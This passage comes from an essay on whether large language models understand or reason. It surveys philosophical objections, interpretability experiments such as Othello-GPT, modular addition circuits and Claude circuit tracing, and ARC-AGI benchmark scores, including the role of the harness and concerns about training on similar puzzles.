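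Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also argue that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In the 1960s, psychologists trained pigeons to tell photographs with people from those without, and the pigeons could then sort pictures they had never seen. The three critics say this doesn't show flexible reasoning beyond what the birds had learned. In a study by Loru and colleagues (2025), people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions and often reached the same verdicts. But when the evidence was mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently, even when the text itself pointed out the uncertainty.

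The study supports their warning about matching answers. It also shows that behaviour can reveal the difference, because the researchers found it by looking at confidence as well as verdicts, without examining the models' internals. The result is a reason to distrust coarse tests, and it suggests how to make better ones.

### Why the same answer counts for more from a person

One objection would remain even if Chen and colleagues had a perfect definition and far better tests. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics who also commented on Daily Nous, argues that an inference to the best explanation must use all the available information, including where the behaviour came from. In a grocer's shop, a glance is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. But if you knew that many people had spent years making imitation fruit, and that some of it might be on the shelf, a glance would no longer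 be enough. For the same reason, Maudlin thinks, it isn't bias to trust an essay less when it comes from a computer. We know from our own case that human brains think, and we know that other people have similar brains, whereas developers train language models to produce the kind of text that thinking people write.

Probability theory shows what difference this makes. If *I* means that a system is intelligent and *B* is the behaviour we observe, then

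P(*I* | *B*)/P(not *I* | *B*) = [P(*I*)/P(not *I*)] × [P(*B* | *I*)/P(*B* | not *I*)].

The odds that a system is intelligent, after we have seen its behaviour, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times more likely the behaviour is from an intelligent system than from an unintelligent one. Suppose, for illustration, that an intelligent writer produces a good essay nine times in ten. If an unintelligent system without any special training would produce one once in a thousand times, a good essay multiplies the odds by 900. The same essay multiplies them by only 1.8 if the unintelligent system was trained on millions of essays and would produce a good one half the time. For another human being, the odds are also very high before we read the essay, because we share a mechanism.

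Maudlin's objection therefore weakens the evidence but does not remove it. How much depends on how well an unintelligent system could imitate intelligent behaviour, and Chen and colleagues can reply that nobody has shown that one could do so across such a wide range of subjects. Maudlin says that language models themselves prove that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being bigger than the visible universe. But this argument assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

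The objection also applies more to some kinds of behaviour than others. The first stage of training rewards something very close to sounding like a person, so passing a Turing test is the least persuasive evidence. Solving a new mathematics problem takes more than writing in the style of a mathematician, though a model might have learned shortcuts that work on the kinds of problems its developers chose.

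### Evidence about novelty and mechanism

Block gives the example of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, black against one and white against the other. Jones copies the first grandmaster's moves in his game against the second, and the second's replies in his game against the first. He appears to play brilliantly, but the grandmasters are playing each other. Block concludes that a performance is misleading to the extent that it merely echoes someone else's intelligence.

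An observer could expose Jones by sending one of the grandmasters home. Similarly, researchers can give a language model problems whose solutions it can't have copied from anyone. If it fails, its earlier successes probably came from copying. Continued success makes copying a much less likely explanation and lowers P(*B* | not *I*) in the formula. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus ask for this kind of evidence when they call for reliable performance on unfamiliar tasks.

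Novelty is hard to define, though, and hard to establish, because a model's training text may include a large part of the internet and developers seldom publish all of it. In the comments on the Leiter Reports post *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, one reader argues that language models only interpolate, or fill gaps between examples they have seen, and that most human work, including science, does the same. Another replies that when examples differ in a very large number of ways, almost any new input falls outside their range, so the distinction between interpolating and going beyond the examples isn't much use. He prefers to ask whether a network is carrying out an identifiable method, which researchers can check by altering its internal states.

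The other way to catch Jones is to look inside, since anyone who watched him walk between the two boards would see what he was doing. Suppose a program outputs 125 for 58 + 67. It may have stored the sum, or it may add the digits and carry the one. If researchers can find and switch off the part that carries, and the program then outputs 115, they have good evidence that it was adding. Interpretability researchers have begun to run experiments of this kind on language models, and these experiments bear directly on understanding as competence.

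Evidence from a model's behaviour and evidence from its internal workings are more convincing together. A mechanism that researchers have traced for a few sums may not be the one the model uses elsewhere, and a program can solve new problems by brute force, as Deep Blue won at chess by examining enormous numbers of positions. It would be very hard to say that a model only reproduces outputs if it solves unfamiliar problems by a method researchers can identify, and fails in predictable ways when they interfere with that method. Feser would still say that the model grasped no meanings, but neither its behaviour nor its internal workings could ever test that claim.

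## What goes on inside language models

Kassan called chatbots oracles because he thought nobody could trace how they arrive at a reply. But in one respect a neural network is much easier to study than a brain, because researchers can record every number in it while it works, change any of them and run the same input again. The hard part is finding out what the numbers represent, which interpretability research tries to do.

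Nearly all language models are transformers, which update each token's vector in a series of stages called layers. The largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and groups of artificial neurons then combine it with associations from training. The final vector determines the probabilities for the next token. Researchers usually expect a concept to correspond to a direction in the space of these vectors, which they call a feature, rather than to a single neuron.

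### Reading a network and altering it

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model registers that a text is about a politician. They run it on many texts, some about politicians and some not, and record the vector **x** from one layer each time. Then they train a probe, a small separate program that tries to tell the two groups apart from the vectors alone. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

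**w** · **x** + *b*.

A probe can test whether a layer of a language model contains information about whether a text is about a politician. The probe multiplies each number in the layer's vector **x** by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and classifies the text as "politician" if the total is positive. For example, if **x** contains the numbers 4 and 1, the weights are 0.5 and −1, and the constant is −0.5, the total is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the result is "politician". If the probe also works on new texts, the layer contains the information. The researchers have to choose the texts carefully, because if all the texts that aren't about politicians are about vegetables, the probe may have learned to detect people in general.

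A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. The worn keys on a keyboard show which letters its owner types most, but the computer never uses the wear. A complex probe can also compute the answer itself from other information in the vector.

Researchers therefore alter the vector and see how the model's output changes. They can remove a feature (ablation), strengthen it (steering) or replace it with its value from a different input (patching). If changing the "politician" feature alters the model's answers in the way researchers would expect from its supposed meaning, and random changes of the same size don't, the model was using the feature.

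*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a well-known example. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input was its name, a description in another language or a photograph. Only that bridge produced the feature's strongest responses. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

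Beckmann and Queloz use results like this to replace the yes-or-no question about understanding with three grades:

- *Conceptual understanding* requires a representation that unites the different ways in which something can appear, as the bridge feature does.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* requires links between representations that match the facts, such as a link from the bridge to San Francisco. In its more demanding form, the model also updates its representations as the facts change.
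- *Principled understanding* requires a compact procedure that generates many facts, so that the model doesn't have to store them one by one.

All three are levels of competence, and none implies felt experience. The scale assumes that understanding is grasping connections, a common view among philosophers who study knowledge. Someone who disagrees can reject the labels and still learn from the experiments how a model gets its answers.

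### A board that the network never saw

In 2023, Li and colleagues presented Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves from games of Othello. Two players put black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move has to trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may flip many times, so the list of moves doesn't directly show its current colour.

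The network nearly always predicted legal moves, even in games with an opening that the researchers had left out of its training. These made up about a quarter of all possible games, and the network couldn't have memorised them. But it might have relied on superficial patterns in the order of moves, so Li and colleagues used probes to test whether its internal activations represented the board. Linear probes for black and white discs did badly, but nonlinear ones had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent.

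This left room for doubt about whether the network represented the board. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate the worry with a climate model, where an expert can find jet streams in the output although nothing in the model represents them. A later analysis led by Neel Nanda mostly removed the doubt. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and it represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" could read the whole board almost perfectly.

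Both teams also edited the network's internal representation of the board. When they changed the colour of a disc or erased one, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board but not in the actual game. This is good evidence that the network uses the representation to predict moves, and it supports the more demanding form of state-of-the-world understanding.

Othello is a small world, with three possible states for each square and no hidden information. Even there, the network relied less on its internal representation of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules were enough by then. Other researchers also found narrow rules in the network, such as one that updates certain squares only when a player moves to A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied.

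### Adding on a clock face

A system can keep track of a board without having learned any general principle, but *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that did learn one. The researchers trained small transformers to add whole numbers from 0 to 112 as if on a clock face with 113 positions. Totals above 112 start again from 0, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 126 − 113 = 13. The network received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, without being given their order or the rule for adding them.

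There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them, about 3,830, and kept the other 8,900 or so for testing. A network could get all the training sums right by storing the answers, much as Block's machine stores conversations, but the stored list would contain none of the test sums.

The network instead learned to compute the answers by an unusual method, which is easier to follow on a clock with 12 positions. Each hour is a turn of 30°, so 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. Together they make 420°, which is one full circle plus 60° and so ends at the same point as 60°, or 2 o'clock. This gives 9 + 5 = 2 without subtracting 12.

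Inside the network, each number is a pair of coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. If *a* and *b* are the two angles, the network combines them with the formulas

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*.

For 9 the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1, and for 5 they are −0.87 and 0.5. The formulas give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 for the total, so its angle is 60°. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. The right answer, 2, scores 1. Its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

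On a single dial with 113 positions, neighbouring answers are only 3.2° apart, so a wrong answer one position away would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. The network avoids this near-tie by using five dials at once, with steps 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large. The neighbouring answer scores 0.71 on the first dial and less than zero on the other four. If all five counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and its neighbour about −2.

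Nanda and colleagues found these sines and cosines in the network's weights, then tested their explanation by altering the network. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from its output, its predictions became much worse. When they removed everything except those five, its average error fell by 70 per cent. They also replaced the activity of 433 of its 512 neurons with values from the formulas their explanation predicted, and its accuracy didn't change.

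The network first memorised the training sums, and soon got all of them right but did badly on the others. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, the rotation mechanism gradually formed, while the error on unseen sums stayed almost as high as before. Then, as training removed the memorised answers, accuracy on unseen sums rose quickly to nearly 100 per cent. Someone tracking only the answers would have seen a sudden improvement and missed the gradual change before it. The training also included a penalty for large weights, which favoured the compact rotation mechanism over a long list of memorised answers. Without that penalty or something similar, the networks never switched from memorising to the rotation mechanism.

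This is Beckmann and Queloz's main example of principled understanding, and it is a good one. Kassan's phrase "only statistics" doesn't describe a network that finds a correct method on its own and uses it on thousands of sums it has never seen. But the network cannot answer 200 + 300, and nothing connects its "55" to fifty-five sheep. Training also doesn't always produce the same method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that different training settings led to different circuits for the same task, though it argues that one abstract algorithm underlies them.

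### Inside a commercial model

Large models are harder to analyze, partly because a single neuron usually does several unrelated jobs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, by training a substitute model to reproduce Haiku's internal activity from 30 million features. Each feature is seldom active and often easy to label. They then traced which features influenced which others in producing a particular answer. Because the substitute is imperfect, they treated the resulting diagrams as hypotheses and tested them on the original model.

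Researchers gave a language model the start of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly continued with "Austin". It might have memorised this answer or worked it out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A diagram of the model's internal calculation showed both a shortcut and the two steps. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", California's capital, so the features for Texas had helped produce the original answer. This supports state-of-the-world understanding in its simpler form, where the facts don't change.

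Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. It used largely the same features for the meaning in each language, and other features to select the language of the reply. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. This result fits the definition of conceptual understanding well, although the researchers had to make the new features six times as active as normal.

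Given the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. This was surprising because the model produces one token at a time and might have been expected to write most of the line before looking for a rhyme. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". When they forced either "rabbit" or "green" on 25 randomly chosen poems, 70 per cent of the new lines ended with the forced word.

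The model is trained to predict the next token, but it evidently prepares for words well beyond that one. It is less clear how often it does this, because the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems. Their method explained the model's behavior to their satisfaction for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Anthropic was also studying its own product. The experiments show that these mechanisms exist, but not how much of the model's ordinary output depends on them.

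### Sums without a general method

Language models can also reach correct answers by a less impressive method than an observer would guess. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters do simple arithmetic. They reported mainly on Meta's Llama3-8B, using problems such as 226 − 68 in which every number was a single token.

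The researchers began with patching: they ran the model on one sum, replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different sum, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. This identified a circuit that accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance on sums it got right. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for each type of sum.

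Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the neurons important for arithmetic to narrow rules. One neuron was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it made the numbers in that range more probable. Others responded to an even first number or to a particular last digit. Several rules together can give the answer even though no single rule does. If the answer lies between 150 and 180 and ends in 8, it must be 158, 168 or 178, and another rule can favour 158.

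To test whether the rules mattered, researchers switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on sums to which the rule applied, and by less on other sums. It didn't fall further because other rules still supported the right answer. The model did much worse when they switched off the neurons for several rules that applied to the same sum.

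Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb, rather than on memorised sums or a proper algorithm. Each rule covers many sums, so this is more than a stored list of answers, but it falls short of principled understanding because nothing guarantees that the rules will together produce the right answer, and sometimes they don't. A child who has learned to carry, by contrast, can add numbers of any length. The comparison is a little unfair, because the models received numbers such as 226 as single symbols rather than as separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues say that models that process each digit separately might work differently.

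Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. When the model adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates that the answer is near 92, and another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5. Together they lead to 95. The feature for adding final digits 6 and 9 was also active outside arithmetic, such as when the model had to fill in the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of that volume is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers substituted a feature for 9 plus 9, the model's answer changed to 1998. Because the model applies the same rule in such different settings, and only where addition is appropriate, the rule is a fairly general competence.

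When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, its answer described a different method, in which it added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. Their diagram for that longer exchange showed the same features as before, and no carrying. Training probably taught the model one process for adding and another for explaining addition, which it learned from explanations people had written. So a model's account of its own reasoning is poor evidence of how it reasons, even when its answer is correct.

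### A good map and a lost taxi

Behaviour can mislead in the other direction too. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi journeys through Manhattan, each given as a starting point, a destination and a series of turns such as "N, NW, E". The best model had learned from random routes, and 99 per cent of its turns were legal.

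Producing legal turns doesn't necessarily mean the model had learned the map, because a random guess also has some chance of being legal. Vafa and colleagues therefore tried to reconstruct the map that the model's routes implied. Their program added nonexistent streets only when a route couldn't otherwise make sense, but the result was still a tangle that included physically impossible streets. The model also did much worse when they forced the taxi off its chosen route three-quarters of the time. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the real street map.

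Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, were the first to look for the map inside the model, and they found a very accurate one. They identified a direction in the model's vectors for each of 4,516 intersections. For 99.6 per cent of the intersections, they could use that direction to tell with at least 90 per cent accuracy whether the taxi was there. To test whether the model used these representations, they changed the taxi's encoded position to an intersection beside its destination. For 99.3 per cent of the intersections they could test, the model's next turn took the taxi from the new position to the destination in at least one journey.

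The model also represented the streets, though less clearly. When the researchers inserted the feature for one intersection and gave the model a turn, the feature for the correct next intersection grew the most in 76.6 per cent of cases and was among the top five in 93.3 per cent. They also found that the model represented the direction of the destination. When they disabled this representation, the taxi still made legal turns but seldom reached distant places.

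The routes looked so bad because the model's directions for different intersections overlap, as they must when vectors of 1,600 numbers represent thousands of intersections. The model's training journeys started nine turns from their destinations, but in the test that produced the tangled map, the typical distance was 32 turns. On long journeys, the signal for the taxi's true position weakened, and the signal for another intersection could become stronger. The model then made a turn that was legal at that intersection but not where the taxi was. This happened on 8.5 per cent of journeys, enough to fill a reconstructed map with imaginary streets. Clearing the interference removed between 63 and 90 per cent of the probability that the model had given to illegal turns, depending on the type of failure.

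Vafa and colleagues were right that the model navigates unreliably, but their explanation, that its map is incoherent, seems to be wrong. The model seems to have a good map but sometimes loses its place on it. On the graded scale, the map supports state-of-the-world understanding, but that understanding fails in use on long journeys. Two of the three researchers who did this reanalysis also devised the scale, so they had a stake in the result, and the work is only a few weeks old. The experiments are detailed enough for other researchers to check.

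### A shared workspace

In 2025, Beckmann and Queloz compared a language model to an enormous committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. A July 2026 study suggests that a model's parts share more than this comparison implies.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) draws on global workspace theory, an idea from neuroscience. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work separately, and a person becomes able to report and use a piece of information when it enters a shared workspace that all of these processes can read. The paper contrasts posture, which people's brains constantly adjust without their noticing, with a plan to go shopping, which people can describe, change and reason about.

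Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude models. They reasoned that whatever belongs to the workspace should be ready for the model to put into words, and they measured this readiness by asking how a slight change to an intermediate vector would affect the final vectors for that token and later ones. For each layer ℓ they calculated

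*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′)/∂*h*(ℓ, *t*),

where *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the vector for token *t* at that layer, *h*(final, *t*′) is the final vector for the same or a later token *t*′, and the average is over a thousand prompts. Averaging separates what a representation generally disposes the model to say from what it happens to do in one context. Applied to any vector in the middle of the model, the method gives a short list of words that the vector makes more likely.

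Some of the words that the researchers read inside the model appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, it simply counted, but the words inside it included "halfway" and "done". When it read a computer program with a bug, the words showed that it had registered the mistake.

Gurnee and colleagues report that the model uses these representations for reasoning as well as for speaking. When the researchers suppressed the representations, the model could still write fluently and take in a text, but it struggled with more complex reasoning when it could not write out its steps. If this result holds up, fluent language and harder reasoning depend on partly different mechanisms in the model. That would explain how a chatbot can sound equally confident whether or not it has worked out its answer.

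The researchers say their method captures the workspace only roughly, because it covers only concepts that correspond to a single token and gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers. They add that a transformer lacks some features of the brain's supposed workspace, such as signals that loop back to earlier stages. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. *J-Space*, an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model and says the finding doesn't demonstrate subjective experience or its absence. Anthropic also published *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, whose contributors include Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory of the brain. Outside researchers will need to repeat the main experiments before anyone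 can rely on the findings as heavily as on the addition result.

### From small networks to large ones

The clearest findings come from networks that perform a single task. Nanda and colleagues warned that large models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks, and that their own analysis took a great deal of manual work. Parts of their result also hold for large language models. Beckmann and Queloz cite several studies in which these models add by combining repeating patterns, such as whether a sum is even or what its last digit is. But the models mix these patterns with rough estimates of size, and nobody has found a single clean circuit like the clock face in them. The Othello result holds up better in larger models, which form strikingly similar internal representations of the board when trained on the game.

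Large networks can keep more of what they learn than small ones. The addition network lost its memorised answers because training penalised large weights and the rotation was enough to do the addition. A large model has room for both the general method and the shortcuts, and doesn't have to drop either. Beckmann and Queloz call the result a "motley mix" of mechanisms, which work in parallel and sometimes compete.

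Merullo and colleagues (2025) found a way to partly separate recitation from reasoning in a language model. They distinguished weights that affect the model's predictions on many different inputs from weights that matter for only a few. When they removed the second kind, the model became worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning remained largely intact. This is evidence against the view that the apparent reasoning is all recitation, though it also confirms that the model does a good deal of reciting.

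When mechanisms in a language model compete, the better one may not determine the output. Researchers found a circuit that correctly handles the logical form of syllogisms, arguments such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". But other circuits respond to whether the statements are plausible, and they can outweigh it, so the model is more likely to reject a valid argument if its premises are absurd. People make the same mistake, but Beckmann and Queloz think they are better at noticing it because they can override a hunch and look for the simplest principle that covers all the cases.

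A correct answer from a large model may come from a general method, a collection of narrow rules, a memorised sentence or some combination of these. The same model may use a different combination for the next question. Even the best mechanisms found so far formed during training and remain fixed afterwards. Beckmann and Queloz call the understanding these mechanisms provide crystallised, and distinguish it from fluid understanding, the ability to find a new principle while working on a new kind of problem.

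## Whether present systems solve unfamiliar problems

A system that only reproduces what it has learned should fail on problems unlike any in its training, while one with fluid understanding should solve at least some of them. The two sides therefore predict different results, but they first have to agree on which problems count as unfamiliar. For example, two long numbers may never have appeared together in any document, but the method for adding them is familiar.

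### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, a French programmer then at Google, tried to make the idea exact in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task proves little if developers know the task in advance, because they can produce as much skill as they like by adding built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knows at the start (its priors), how much practice it gets, and how far the test differs from the practice. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that becomes more skilled is more intelligent.

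Chollet measured the gap between practice and test, which he called generalization difficulty, with a formula that can be written as

GD = *H*(*S* | *S*₀) / *H*(*S*).

Here *S* is the shortest program that does well enough on the test, and *S*₀ is the shortest program that does perfectly on the practice examples. *H*(*S*) is the length of the shortest description of *S*, and *H*(*S* | *S*₀) is the length of the shortest program that produces *S* when given *S*₀. Suppose every practice example is a list of three items to be reversed. A program that swaps the first and last items is enough. If the test lists also have three items, the program needs no changes and the difficulty is zero, but if they have ten, it needs rewriting. If *H*(*S*) is 200 bits and *H*(*S* | *S*₀) is 150 bits, the difficulty is 150/200, or 0.75. No general method can calculate *H*, so the formula is more useful for guiding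 the design of tests than for scoring them.

Chollet did not claim to have found the "one true" definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts it as a sign of intelligence. Kassan would have trouble rejecting the test, because he defines intelligence as dealing flexibly and creatively with novel situations, which is very close to Chollet's definition.

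### Grids and games

Chollet published his paper with a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. In one public puzzle, the first grid contains green outlines, some closed and some with gaps. The second is identical except that yellow fills every closed outline. The puzzles contain no words or cultural symbols, and solving them requires only knowledge that Chollet thinks people have almost from birth, such as that objects hold together and what "inside" means.

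The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a harder set of grids, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first set and 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2.

The third test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has at most seven controls, including an undo button and a click. In one game, cd82, one control turns a bucket and another dips it in paint, and the player has to reproduce a pattern shown in the top left corner. Players have to work out for themselves what the controls do and what the goal is.

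ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how Claude Opus 4.7 failed the game cd82 in spring 2026. By its sixth move the model had noted that one control rotated the bucket and another applied paint, but it never worked out that it should rotate the bucket first and then dip it to match the pattern, and it scored zero.

If a typical successful person finishes a level in *h* moves and the AI takes *a*, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a small bonus for beating the person. An AI that takes twice as many moves as the person scores 25 per cent. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, an AI that finishes the first two at the human pace and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2)/15, or 20 per cent. The testers stop an AI when it has used five times the human number of moves on a level. An AI that finished every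 level just inside that limit would score about 4 per cent, so one that scores below 1 per cent finished hardly any levels.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. An ordinary person would not necessarily score 100 per cent. OpenAI estimated from the published logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the easier, public games.

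### The scores

When the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark came out, the best reasoning models scored under 4 per cent. By July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 90.4 per cent for that model, and by November GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8 per cent.

This improvement is weaker evidence of fluid intelligence than it looks. The foundation itself believes that training now prepares models for the first two tests, whether or not developers intended it to. A model can generate puzzles in the same format, solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the ones it got right, millions of times over. The hidden test puzzles are then new examples of a very familiar kind. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think provided some direct evidence of this familiarity. The puzzles reach a model as grids of digits, and the testers didn't tell it which colour each digit stands for, but in its working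 it called 3 green and 6 magenta, which is the standard ARC colouring.

ARC-AGI-3 was designed to make this harder, with hidden games that use different mechanics from the 25 public ones. The foundation also had a test for duplication. Two games were probably too alike if one program could play both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs combined. The main results on one hidden set of 55 games follow.

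| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Even the four standard results aren't fully comparable. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that, around the start of June, the testers reworded the prompt to invite models to carry notes from one move to the next. They did not retest the earlier models because it would have cost about $40,000. The new prompt might have raised Opus 4.6's score, but it is unlikely to account for most of the gap between 0.5 and 62.7 per cent.

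Astra is no longer the only top scorer. ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 include scores of 100 per cent for GPT-6.2, 99.1 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. The list doesn't specify the harness used, but its GPT-6 score is close to Astra's with OpenAI's own settings, so the other models may have had similar help.

### What the harness adds

The harness matters so much here because it determines what information a model keeps between moves. In July, OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. OpenAI's models produce private reasoning before they reply, and the official harness discarded it after every move. The model had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plan behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters,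 the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI reran the public games, keeping the private reasoning and summarising old material, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

The two harnesses in the table differ in much the same way. In the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for every setting tested. In one comparison, Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 percentage points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

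TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far in taking this as proof of its title. The adapter contains no strategy for any of the games, and GPT-5.6 Sol with the same kind of memory scored 38.3 per cent on easier games. More memory would not have helped a model that couldn't work out the rules. TNW is right, though, to object to the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent, because the two scores came from different harnesses.

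Some harnesses do supply the intelligence. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored zero with or without it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet, when OpenAI published its July result, as ruling out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepting general settings that any customer can use. This rule seems sensible, because the human testers remembered their plans between moves, so a model that does the same has no unfair advantage.

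The standard score instead measures whether a model can decide for itself what to write down. Astra was worse at this than at playing. Strangely, it scored 35.2 per cent in the standard harness with no reasoning effort but only 17.5 per cent with low effort. This may be because thoughts in its visible reply were kept for the next move, while private ones were lost.

With its memory intact, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. But its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the human testers earned around $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. The move count also leaves out practice during training, which Chollet's definition requires to be included. If OpenAI trained Astra on thousands of similar games, it had far more experience than the move count shows.

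### Whether the games were really new

Nobody outside the AI companies knows what data their models were trained on. Claude Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Anthropic has not explained why Opus 5 scored so much higher on that test than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private set of puzzle games called Witness, found a far smaller improvement on those games. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on that genre of game.

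Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, replied that one bad game may be a fluke. He added that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across his games as a whole.

In the November results, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 per cent on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9 per cent. On the games, Inkling scored 2.6 per cent and Sonnet 72.4 per cent. If ARC-AGI-2 measured a general ability to deal with new problems, one would expect their game scores to be closer. The harness may explain part of the gap, and so may training on long tasks of many steps, which need not include puzzle games. But the figures support the worry in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that an ARC score may measure aptitude for one class of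 puzzle.

Even so, a model that had only practised similar games would still have to work out the rules of this one, and Astra did so quickly. It kept notes in a shorthand it made up as it played, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a separate test that allowed it to run code, it built what people mean by a world model. It wrote a program to navigate a maze, added rules for combat and moving guards, and used another program to compare its predictions with what happened.

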